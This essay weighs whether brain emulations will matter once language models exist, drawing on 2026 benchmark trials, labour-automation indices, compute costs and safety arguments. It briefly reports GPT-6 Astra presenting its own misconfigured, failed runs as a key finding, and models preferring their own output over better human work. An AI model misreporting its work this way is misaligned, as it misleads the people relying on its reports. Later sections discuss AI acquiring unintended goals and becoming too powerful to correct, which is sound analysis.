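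The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their text output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

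*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round that November with newer models, again six of them. None met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

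Epoch's standard is hard, and many capable people would fail to meet it on their first day. But a new employee who saw twenty of Epoch's charts would probably start to imitate them, and would do better after a month of corrections. So the trial is decent evidence that language models are still weaker than people at learning what an employer wants. It's weaker evidence about the breadth of their abilities, since all the tasks come from one small organisation.

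A larger test of whether AI can replace human workers, the Remote Labor Index, uses 240 freelance projects worth an average of $600 each, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. By July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, had done so on 16.1% of projects, according to The Decoder.

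Software development at Google shows a milder version of the same shortfall. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That percentage doesn't measure how much work people did, because a change counts the same whether an engineer gave one sentence of guidance or rewrote half the code.

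### Where they match or beat people

The most striking evidence against this argument comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on its hardest tier, so the test can no longer distinguish between the best models. AI then helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, in November 2026. An OpenAI model also produced a proof in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checkable version.

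These results show great depth in one subject, and Hanson could answer that computer chess once looked just as impressive. Mathematics suits AI training because a computer can often check the answer. Hong and colleagues give this as one reason why models do better on benchmarks than at useful work, and add that developers sometimes train models towards a particular test.

The comparison with chess programs is limited because they could only play chess, whereas GPT-6 Astra also writes software, browses the web and operates a computer. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch's index and scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. Its abilities are uneven, but the gap is far smaller than the one between a chess program's ability to play chess and its ability to hold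 a conversation.

There is also some evidence that models can learn unfamiliar things quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so players have to discover the rules by trying things. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. But the puzzles are short, and doing well on them doesn't show that a model could build up skill in a job over several months.

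Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. In July, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records and messages and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. It used Claude to investigate how each kind of task was being done and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded each kind on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

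"AI leads" is the level just below full autonomy. The AI does most of the task while a person gives high-level instructions and supervises. Over 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at or above the level before "AI leads", where AI collaborates with people, but Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of it.

Claude graded Claude, which is a weakness. Hong found in Epoch's November trial that models preferred their own output to better human work, and a similar bias could inflate the 26%. But if the bias stayed about the same, it wouldn't explain such a large rise in six months. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and have them monitor measures like this one.

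Google's 88% and Anthropic's 26% are compatible. If Claude does most of a task under an engineer's direction, Anthropic can say that Claude led it, while Google's method would count any resulting code change as steered by a person. Epoch's trial fits both figures, because a model can do most of the work for a supervisor even if every draft needs correcting. These results are consistent with language models having become very productive assistants that can't yet do most jobs unsupervised.

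### How long the gaps might last

Step 3 of the reconstructed argument is right that language models in late 2026 still lack some of what an employee has. Step 4 requires those gaps to last until emulation works, which by Schons's optimistic estimate won't be before the late 2040s.

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of the pace. The best score was 2.5% when the index began, about eight months before the 16.1% result. Shares can't grow past 100%, so it makes sense to follow the odds, meaning successes divided by failures:

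- At 2.5%, the odds are 2.5 ÷ 97.5 ≈ 0.026.
- At 16.1%, they are 16.1 ÷ 83.9 ≈ 0.19, about 7.5 times higher.

If the odds rose 7.5-fold every eight months, the score would reach about 59% in March 2027 and pass 90% in November 2027. At a sixteenth of that pace, it would pass 90% in late 2047, around Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Two measurements can't establish a trend, and the last projects may be much harder than the first. A freelance project is also easier to hand over than a whole job. Still, progress would have to slow a great deal for emulation to catch up on this measure.

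Epoch's experience supports the same conclusion. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, had tried to automate his own job that February, but AI failed every task. He predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

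Hanson may still be right that general ability consists of many separate tools, but his timetable also assumes that people will have to add them slowly. A single training run can improve a model's mathematics, programming and writing together, so people may not need to invent each tool separately.

The defence would be stronger if one gap remained despite every attempt to close it. Lasting learning on the job is the best candidate, since so many jobs depend on it. But existing emulations can't learn either. If the inability to learn kept designed AI below human level for decades, emulation would need its own solution before it could benefit from the delay.

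### An existing system against a finished one

People who make this argument compare the language models of 2026, faults included, with an emulation that works perfectly. Language models are far more general than the fly and worm models that exist today. The fairer comparison is between a finished emulation and the designed AI that exists by then, perhaps in 2050. The shortcomings of Fable 5.2 are weak evidence about how general that AI will be.

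An em's abilities also might not arrive all at once, since people can lose one ability and keep others. After surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, he could still hold a conversation and reason normally, but he could hardly form any new lasting memories. An emulation with a faulty model of one brain region might be uneven in a similar way. Its builders would have to find and repair the faults one at a time, so "all-or-nothing" describes only an emulation that has already passed its tests.

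Where language models are less general than an emulated person, their narrowness probably makes emulation slower to arrive. A language model that can do only a sixth of freelance projects already has paying customers, and their money helps fund the next model. Nobody would hire a partly finished emulation, so its backers would have to fund the work for decades before it could do any human job, while revenue from designed AI covered more and more of that AI's development.

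The remaining argument is that a finished em would have an advantage over designed AI because its generality would come with the copy. Nobody would have to build its abilities one by one, or even list them, because tact, common sense and the habit of noticing when an experiment has gone wrong would all be in the scan if the original person had them. An employer would also know roughly what to expect, since an em's weaknesses would mostly be the original person's, which former colleagues could describe. Developers often discover a language model's gaps only when it fails at something, as GPT-6 Astra did when 22% of its runs were empty. These advantages might make an em worth hiring for some jobs even if designed AI had reached human level years earlier, as long as the em was cheap enough to run.

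## The argument that emulations will matter even if other AI comes first

Ems that arrived after other human-level AI could still find work if they did some jobs better or more cheaply, and Hanson argued in his Overcoming Bias post "Why Age of Em Will Happen" that they would. The post is dated 9 July 2019 in *Our Future*, Arjun Panickssery's archive of Hanson's posts. That was a few months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, about a year before GPT-3 and more than three years before ChatGPT. Hanson therefore didn't write the post as an answer to the language-model boom, but it can serve as one because its argument doesn't need ems to come first.

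### Ems as latecomers

Hanson argues in the post that, as a rule, an old technology lasts longer when the new one's advantage varies a lot between uses. Mental work and software are both extremely varied. People might therefore keep many mental jobs long after computers had taken most of them, just as they still do many physical tasks by hand.

Hanson thought better computer hardware could cut this short, because brains hardly improve while better chips help every kind of software. A large enough hardware advantage could outweigh the variety, and people would lose nearly every job to computers. Emulation would remove that advantage, because ems would run on the same hardware as other programs. Hanson expected that ems and other software would then each keep some jobs for a long time. Since ems would soon be much cheaper than people, he also expected "a big reversion", in which ems took back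 many of the jobs that people had recently lost to computers.

Hanson's essay *How Does Brain Code Differ?* suggests which jobs would suit emulations. He expected brains to do best near the top of an organisation, where each decision affects many others and the considerations change slowly. He expected ordinary software to handle the small, self-contained tasks that change quickly.

In the same essay, Hanson wrote that whichever kind of code has lately done a task has an advantage in keeping it, and a further advantage if it also does the surrounding tasks. In 2019 this favoured brains, but it will favour language-model agents if they do an organisation's central work for twenty years before the first em is ready, because companies will have built their records and routines around the agents. A commenter on Overcoming Bias similarly objected that emulated brains would "arrive late to the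 party" and have little economic significance.

Hanson's picture of artificial software is also out of date. He mostly described code that programmers write, and mentioned only in passing that people generate "a few parts" of it by statistical analysis of large datasets. Language models come from that kind of process, and they are now emulations' main competition.

### From 5% to 80%

Hanson concluded that *The Age of Em* would still be "pretty relevant" if ems earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared. At 2026 levels of output, that is about $12 trillion a year, enough to pay 300 million full-time employees $20 an hour. Ems would still be a much smaller part of the economy than in the book, where they do nearly all the work.

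Hanson also became much more confident. The post quotes a passage from the book in which he expected its analysis to usefully inform at least 5% of future situations, whether or not its assumptions held. (Alexander's 2016 review quotes the figure as 10%, and it's unclear why the two differ.) Hanson now gave the book an 80% chance of being a useful guide and offered to bet at even odds. When a reader asked what had changed his mind in three years, he told the reader to take him at his word about the theoretical arguments in the post.

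Hanson's 5% and 80% estimates aren't directly comparable. The 5% was a minimum share of future situations, while the 80% is the probability that the book will be useful at all. He had also broadened what counted as success to include a world in which ems earn only a tenth of all income. If 5% had been his probability, his odds would have gone from 19 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour, a 76-fold change, which would be a lot to base on a theory about software without new data.

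Hanson offered to bet that, within some number of economic doublings after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when more than some share of world income pays for em work, and that his book will be a useful guide to the world during that period. He left both numbers open.

This claim is different from the emulation-first forecast, and weaker. It allows other AI to arrive first, since ems can win back only jobs that computers have already taken. It also has no deadline, because it applies only once ems are cheap. Even if that takes until 2300, the delay won't prove Hanson wrong, and if it never happens, the claim can't be tested. In a 2017 comment, Hanson had likewise written that the book's forecasts don't depend much on when the transition happens.

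One reader offered Hanson a bet that the salaries of ems, defined as uploads of specific people who keep their memories and personalities, would always stay below 10% of GDP. Hanson suggested settling it within ten doublings of the economy after the cost of renting an em reached about the median human wage. The reader expected most of the fast growth to come from other AI before then, so ten more doublings could take very long. The reader instead suggested ten doublings or ten years, whichever was shorter.

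### One team or many

Hanson's confidence depends on how general AI arrives. In the 2019 post, he wrote that the world economy might slowly collect many specific tools until its software is general, or one research team might find a few key insights and quickly build a system that does nearly all mental work better than anything else. He called the second possibility "pretty crazy", but accepted that such a system might displace ems as quickly as it displaced people. If no single team ever invents general AI, he thought it much more plausible that ems would have plenty to do whenever they arrived.

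Hanson has been largely right that no single team would pull far ahead. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions in a debate that began in 2008 between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far ahead of everything else. Hanson expected AI designs to converge and projects to share their improvements, and the reviewer judges him clearly right on both. Most leading systems now use transformers, and a better transformer can help with speech and images as well as text. Hanson also thought computing power mattered more than clever new designs, which fits the growth of neural networks after 2012. The reviewer prefers Yudkowsky's view of emulation, because Hanson thought during the debate that ems were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first.

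But it doesn't follow that ems will have plenty of work. Language models became broadly capable in a way that fits neither of Hanson's possibilities. Several companies adopted the same basic method, and each new version improved at many tasks at once. A widely shared method can replace ems in these tasks as completely as a method that one team keeps secret.

The convergence Hanson correctly predicted weakens his case that emulations and other AI will coexist, because that case relied on artificial software being very diverse. He argued that a technology is more likely to win outright when its versions have "some simple essential commonality", as asphalt roads do. Language models have more of this commonality than the software he was writing about.

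Language models' uneven abilities still give his argument some support, since ems could do the work that the models remain unable to do. But that gap would have to last until emulation worked, and ems would have to fill it at a price someone would pay.

### What an hour of emulated thought costs

Running on the same chips doesn't mean using them equally well, because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's machinery as well as its thinking. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts a price on this. At $2 per chip-hour, the 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips that hold one emulation cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. They could run it at up to about five times human speed, so an hour's rent would buy between one and five hours of thought:

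cost per hour of thought = chips × $2 ÷ speed

| Chips | Rent per hour | Per hour of thought at human speed | At five times human speed | Multiple of a $200-an-hour worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | 20–100 |
| 20,000 (central estimate) | $40,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 | 40–200 |
| 40,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $16,000 | 80–400 |

The memo's $200 figure is for a senior knowledge worker. Most people earn far less, and Hanson starts counting time only once ems match the median worker.

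The cost gap with language models is wider. Companies price a model's output in tokens, which are word fragments, and a 2,000-word document takes about 3,000 of them. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, writing the document costs 3 to 9 cents. If a person would need three hours to write it, the person costs $600 and the emulation costs $24,000 to $120,000. A model that used a hundred times as many tokens on planning and drafts would still cost less than $10. The model's document might be worse, but a buyer could pay for many attempts, and for a person to choose among them, and still spend less than the emulation would cost.

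The 20,000 chips could also run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading model at once. If future models need a hundred chips each, the number falls to 200. An employer would choose the em only if its work was worth more than the combined work of those copies.

Economists often point out that a person can still find work when a machine is better at everything, because the machine's time is scarce and better spent elsewhere. The person's brain has no other use, so it's worth employing even at a low wage. An em lacks this protection because its owner could run something else on the same chips. Hanson saw shared hardware as the ems' great advantage over people, but it also makes them compete directly with designed AI for every chip.

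### What could make emulations cheaper

Cheaper hardware could bring the cost of an em down to that of a human worker. If the cost halved every two and a half years, the price of an hour of thought would fall from $8,000 to $200 in about 13 years and to $20, near an ordinary wage, in about 22. That would be around 2048, roughly Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation. So the 2026 prices don't show that ems would cost more than people when they arrived. But the steady halving is an assumption, and it would have to apply to memory, which determines the number of chips needed.

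Simpler emulations could also help. Many synapses are weak, and a modeller might delete the weakest 50% to 90% of them, cutting the memory needed by a factor of two to ten. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain simulation, and the memo's low and central estimates already assume some of it. Simulating the neurons would then set the limit, because it takes about 2,300 chips at human speed, or $4,600 an hour, however few synapses remain. Deleting synapses therefore couldn't quite bring the price down to the $4,000 in the table. A much simpler neuron model might need only a hundredth of that computation, but researchers don't yet know whether it would behave enough like the real cell.

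Distilling the emulation into a smaller network could save far more computation. The memo cites an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that about 10¹⁵ operations per second might be enough for the brain's mental work, hundreds of times fewer than the detailed emulation uses. A single H100 can perform roughly that many neural-network operations per second. If the network also fitted in the chip's memory, an hour of thought would cost about $2, cheap enough to start Hanson's clock almost anywhere.

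Copying how someone responds over the next few seconds might be fairly easy. Capturing how their beliefs and memories change over years would be much harder, because engineers might have to run the full emulation for years to produce the training data. Even at the fastest speed, each simulated year would cost about $70 million by the central estimate. The result would also be a network trained on a person's behaviour, rather like a language model, so it might not count as an em.

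None of these savings gives ems a clear advantage over designed AI. Cheaper chips help both. If a network small enough for one chip could do everything a particular person does, developers could probably train another network of the same size to do most jobs without the person's limitations. According to the memo, evolution had to work with slow chemistry and limited space, and much of the brain does things that abstract work doesn't need. A faithful copy would inherit the effects of those constraints along with the unneeded functions.

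Hanson's defence therefore requires ems to compete on price with both people and designed AI. Ems could plausibly become as cheap as people if hardware keeps improving for decades. To hold 10% of world income, they would also have to beat designed AI on a large share of jobs, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Their best chance would be in work where the customer wants a human mind, or one particular person. Someone might pay a great deal for a copy of a trusted lawyer or a favourite novelist, but such customers seem unlikely to spend $12 trillion a year.

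### The book as a guide to AI agents

Some readers use *The Age of Em* to think about language models. One commenter on Overcoming Bias thought the book's exact mechanism was unlikely, but reported thinking about its economics "whenever I try to imagine abundant LLMs". On this defence, the book correctly described an economy of copyable workers, and its only mistake was to expect those workers to be brain emulations.

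Ems and AI agents are most alike in how they can be copied. In the book, a firm trains one excellent em and makes as many copies as it has work for. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes AI products that already did something similar. Grok 4 Heavy ran several agents in parallel on the same problem, and Claude Code could give parts of a programming job to other copies of the model.

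The book's argument about wages also applies to other kinds of AI. Suppose a copy of a trained worker costs $5 an hour to run and its work sells for $50. Anyone with access to the worker and some hardware can profit by running another copy. Suppliers keep adding copies until the price falls close to $5, and people doing the same work have to accept about the same pay. The argument applies whether or not the worker has a human mind, but it depends on competition. Only a few companies own the best language models, so they may be able to charge well above their costs.

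The argument also requires copies that can do the job. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that cheap ems could do "pretty much anything a human can do", so people would lose their jobs to them. Language-model agents are cheap enough in 2026 but can't yet replace most workers, so the argument applies to particular tasks and not to wages in general.

Ozyrus drew the stronger conclusion in the 2023 post that welcomed "the decade of Em". Ozyrus imagined a company replacing its marketing department with many AI agents and one expert who checked their output. Once the company noticed that the expert was approving everything unchanged, it would replace the expert with another agent.

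Economists have since worked on the same question without emulations. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys what might happen if agents carried out long, complex tasks across the economy with little oversight. In *Import AI 447*, Clark (2026) summarises a paper called "Some Simple Economics of AGI", which describes an economy where machines do most of the work. People either monitor and verify what the agents do, or make things that customers value because a person made them. Ozyrus's marketing expert has a monitoring job and loses it. Hanson's retired humans do neither kind of work and live on their investments, an option closed to anyone who has none when the transition comes.

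Hanson's forecast of very fast growth doesn't depend much on ems either. In his talk on the book, he says the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every thousand years when they farmed, and every fifteen years since industry began. Each change made growth between about 67 and 250 times faster. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The pattern doesn't show which technology would cause the change, so AI agents fit it as well as ems do.

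However, two past changes are very little to extrapolate from. Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* reprints the Econlib reviewer's assessment that the world economy will never double in as little as a year, because it faces too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. "Never" is too strong, but the bottlenecks would slow an economy of agents just as they would slow one of ems.

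| Conclusion in the book | What it needs | Does it fit AI agents in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms copy their best trained workers | Software workers | Yes |
| Pay falls to nearly the cost of hardware | Cheap copies and competing suppliers | Partly, for tasks agents do well |
| People live on investments instead of wages | Cheap copies that can do nearly every job | Not yet |
| Output doubles every few weeks | Cheap copies and factories that can build almost everything | Not yet |
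| Copies of one person form close-knit clans | Human loyalties and a shared past | Doubtful |
| Ems keep human habits of love, religion and leisure | Human minds | No |

The last two rows contain much of what is distinctive in the book. Hanson could use psychology and history to predict how ems would behave because he assumed that their minds would stay human. That assumption requires engineers to find brains too tangled to redesign, at least for a while. In an argument about this among readers of the 2019 post, one thought employers would remove an em's interest in love and alliances and reward it directly for finishing its work. Another replied that whatever lets people love a spouse probably also attaches them to colleagues and firms, so removing it would damage the worker. If the first reader is right, the book's social predictions are unreliable even for ems.

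Language-model agents have learned a great deal about human behaviour, but they don't need sleep, don't save for retirement, and have no childhood in common with other copies of the same model. An economist can use the book's chapters on wages and copying to think about these agents, but the chapters on family and religion would be misleading.

The book's ems are also much faster than the first real ones would probably be. To fit a century-long career into a month, an em has to run about 1,200 times as fast as a person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls even ten times human speed unlikely on 20,000 chips. Above a hundred times human speed, each simulation step would have to finish in less than a microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to travel between chips and back. Better hardware or simpler models could raise these limits. Without such improvements,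 an em might run at five times human speed and gain only five months of experience in the month a fast-growing economy took to double. Hanson's ems have a lifetime to adjust to each doubling, but these slower ems would find the changes nearly as hard to follow as ordinary people would.

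## Emulation as a hedge and as a safeguard

People can stop predicting that emulation will come first and still want scientists to work on it. Koene recommends it as a hedge, in case the growth behind language models stops before they reach human level. Others recommend it because they think a copied human would be safer than designed AI. Neither argument depends on emulations being cheap enough to compete for ordinary jobs.

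### Koene's hedge

Koene made his case in June 2024 in a short essay, *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*. It builds on *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the same month. Aschenbrenner argued that nobody knows how much computing power AGI will need, but that developers are moving through the range of possible amounts unusually fast. He estimated that "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with how efficiently programs use it, would grow about 100,000-fold in four years and about ten-billion-fold over the decade. Moore's law, the steady improvement of ordinary chips, brought only a 10- to 30-fold gain per decade even in its heyday.

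Aschenbrenner thought that most of this growth could happen only once:

- **Spending:** A million dollars used to be an outrageous amount to spend on a model. By the end of the decade, developers will probably have clusters of chips costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion, which is about as much as anyone can afford. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy. At 2% a year, a tenfold increase would take 116 years.
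- **Chips:** Designers have specialised their chips for AI and cut the precision of the numbers from 64 bits to 8. Once the chips are fully specialised, little of this gain will be left.
- **Algorithms:** Most of the best technical people will already be working on AI, so the research workforce can't keep multiplying. Aschenbrenner was least certain about this one.

If the expansion doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, he concluded, AGI might be a long way off.

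Koene thought this last possibility deserved as much attention as the hopeful one. If clusters in the $100 billion to $1 trillion range don't yield AGI, building bigger ones will probably cost more than hiring human researchers to do the same work. Progress will then depend on new ideas, and those "may very well have to come from the human brain". Koene expected the outcome to be clear within a few years, and advised anyone who wanted to hedge to start working on emulation now.

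He doesn't predict in the essay that scaling will fail, or that an em would be the first human-level AI if it did.

### Why he wants whole circuits

Ordinary neuroscience also produces ideas about the brain, but Koene wants emulation in particular because he thinks the brain combines several algorithms to do things that no single algorithm could do, however much computing power it had. For example, the visual cortex combines simple features into complex ones, while the hippocampus and a neighbouring region can store an event after one experience. Someone who studied only one region might learn its algorithm but miss how the brain combines it with the others.

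Koene also wants modellers to work from detailed scans of a particular brain. Neuroscientists often guess what a circuit does merely from the correlation between its activity and behaviour. In a model built from one individual's wiring, they could follow a thought from beginning to end, including the learned patterns it depends on, and test each step.

In support, he cites a 2017 paper by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who tried neuroscientists' methods on the processor of an early games console. They knew the chip's complete wiring and had a simulation of it that could run *Donkey Kong*, in which they could record every transistor and disable them one at a time. The standard analyses found many patterns but didn't explain how the chip processed information.

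The experiment supports Koene's complaint about correlations, but it also poses a problem for his hedge, which works only if researchers understand what they have copied. Jonas and Kording already had the equivalent of a working emulation, and that alone didn't give them the understanding they wanted. Hanson, by contrast, had recommended emulation as a way to get a mind without understanding it.

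### Has the growth run out?

Koene's test won't be complete until developers have built clusters of that size and trained models on them. Aschenbrenner's window of five to ten years ends between 2029 and 2034. In December 2026, we can check whether the returns to scaling have already started to shrink.

The best new evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure its errors as "loss", the average of −log p over many word fragments, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Using natural logarithms, a probability of 50% contributes 0.69 and a probability of 90% contributes 0.11, so lower loss is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale.

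In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published results for 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed these results on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

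In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Someone who had seen only the pretraining record in late 2025 could reasonably have thought that Koene's stall had begun. Pretraining then started improving again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large.

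A commenter on the forum LessWrong offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). The commenter suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in about March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and made better use of its computing power. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing. If it's right, the steep fall reflects a one-time gain of the kind Aschenbrenner described, and the curve could flatten again.

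The measurements also have limits. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts this. Kaplan (2026) showed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, so the general improvement isn't unique to OpenAI. Kaplan adds that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

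METR researchers noted on 5 December that two broader capability indices had not broken from their trends as OpenAI's loss had, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the difference, they offered the hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The trends may already have been steep. That April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. It compared several growth curves by how well each predicted results it hadn't been fitted to.

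Progress showed no sign of running out in late 2026, which makes a stall in the next year or two less likely than it seemed when Koene wrote. This is much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because the argument was always that progress would slow after spending stopped multiplying, and spending is still multiplying.

### What a stall would favour

If developers build trillion-dollar clusters and still fall short of human-level AI, Koene's hedge would be useful for what it revealed about the brain's algorithms. But engineers could use such a discovery in designed AI as soon as they understood it, and they would already have very large clusters to run it on. Brain-inspired AI would then probably arrive before emulation, and the emulation-first forecast would be wrong.

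After a stall, emulation would reach human-level AI first only if nobody found the missing insight before someone had copied a whole human brain. Koene's argument for studying circuits together doesn't show this. A mouse's visual cortex and hippocampus also work together, so researchers could study them in a mouse emulation, which on Schons's optimistic schedule would come about a decade before a human one.

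The brain's design might not supply what language models lack, either. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the best public methods and text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If large models behave similarly, a developer who had run out of money for chips might gain more from finding better data than from copying the brain's design. However, the experiments used far less computing power than leading models do, and progress might stall because the data had stopped improving.

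*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers a version of Koene's scenario with a 20% chance per decade that AI research stalls and neuroscience supplies the missing idea, bringing progress forward by five years. On average that would save one year in every ten. The memo's author thinks these numbers are generous, but even a few per cent could justify spending far more on brain research than emulation now gets. The hedge is therefore a fairly good reason to fund the research, though it gives little reason to expect an em to be the first human-level AI.

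### Why copied humans might be safer

Those who defend emulation as a safeguard worry that designed AI might acquire goals its developers didn't intend and become too powerful to correct. A faithful em would have roughly the values of the person copied, and its makers could choose someone with a long record of good judgement. Trusted ems could then check the work of designed AI faster than biological people can, and their existence might reduce the demand for more powerful systems. Eth relied on a similar argument in 2017 when he hoped emulation would arrive first.

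In May 2024, 60 experts met in Berkeley, California, for a two-day workshop on whether emulation and related technologies could help align AGI, meaning make its goals compatible with human values. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technologies, organised it. Allison Duettmann of the institute and Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, chaired it. The institute's summary describes four approaches:

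- high-fidelity digital copies of the brain
- rougher models that combine brain data with AI, which their supporters expect to be faster and cheaper
- brain-computer interfaces, which it considers expensive, slow and risky as a way to align AGI
- AI that incorporates empathy and other social traits

Only the high-fidelity approach aims at anything like Hanson's ems, and the last approach is a way of designing AI. The summary still calls emulation a theoretical construct, reports uncertainty about the cost and timing of every path, and doesn't predict that emulation will arrive before AGI.

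It is unclear which route Sandberg now expects to come first. AISafety.info attributes to him a median date of 2064 for emulation technology, without a comparable date for other routes. He also took part in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a proposed crash programme to upload people, but that doesn't show that he expects emulation to come first.

People in these discussions also bring up "Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal", a 2021 essay by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He imagines people who live in software and can be copied, paused or run at high speed. They could make the economy grow much faster, and social scientists could learn a great deal by giving copies of the same person different experiences. Whoever controlled the software could also make a society extremely stable, which might permanently protect people's rights or keep a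 dictator in power. Karnofsky argues mainly that the stakes are enormous, not that copied people would make AI safe. Elsewhere in the series, he treats advanced AI as something that could lead to digital people.

### When the research is only partly successful

The safety benefits of emulation come only at the end of the research, when the copy is faithful enough to trust, but the risks could begin much earlier. If a laboratory spent years testing a good model of a mouse's cortex before moving on to larger brains, someone else could take the model, enlarge it and train it on useful tasks. The result might be a powerful AI with some of the brain's learning ability but without a person's values.

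The laboratory might create the same problem itself. If it couldn't measure how some neurons change, it could train those parts of the model until the whole model performed well. But it is easier to train a system to be useful than to be human in every way that matters. Each gap engineers filled this way would make the emulation less like the person they copied and weaken the main reason for trusting it.

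Keeping the work secret would help only if a large team could work for years and solve most of the field's problems without publishing or losing staff. Byrnes has a narrower worry, about research into how the cortex learns. He thinks mapping the brain's wiring could help safety overall, because it would show how older parts of the brain produce drives such as compassion. Researchers could then try to give designed AI similar drives, which would not require a finished emulation.

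How much partial success would speed up AI is disputed. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by about a day. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that the money would add about 7% to the relevant neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days for each year of AI progress

The memo gives the low 3% because neuroscience inspired the first neural networks but had no meaningful part in developing transformers or backpropagation, the standard method for training networks. This history may be a poor guide, though, since nobody has yet had a detailed working model of a mammal's brain to borrow from.

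This dispute puts the two defences in conflict. Koene's hedge is valuable only if studying the brain can teach engineers to build better AI, while the safeguard works best if it can't, or if they learn too late to matter. Someone who accepts both has to explain why the research would help a stalled AI industry but not one moving dangerously fast.

### Whether an em would deserve trust

A perfect emulation would be only as trustworthy as the person it copied, and that person would never have lived as software that can copy or modify itself. Many people behave well partly because others can stop them, and an emulation that could make a thousand copies of itself might be much harder to stop.

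The memo also warns that if an emulation's rules for how synapses change were slightly wrong, uploading might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". It objects to plans for making an em superintelligent while keeping its human values, because if ordinary drugs can alter a personality, a large increase in intelligence could alter it far more. Developers who only want information about human values can ask living people or study language models, which have learned a lot about those values from human writing.

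According to the memo, designed AI might even be easier to trust, because developers can see more of its internal workings and will have tested it more. This seems overconfident. Operators could also record every simulated neuron in an em, and they could see the numbers inside either system without knowing what they mean. People at least have long experience of judging other people. An accurate em would probably start with an advantage in familiar situations, but could lose much of it as its circumstances became less human.

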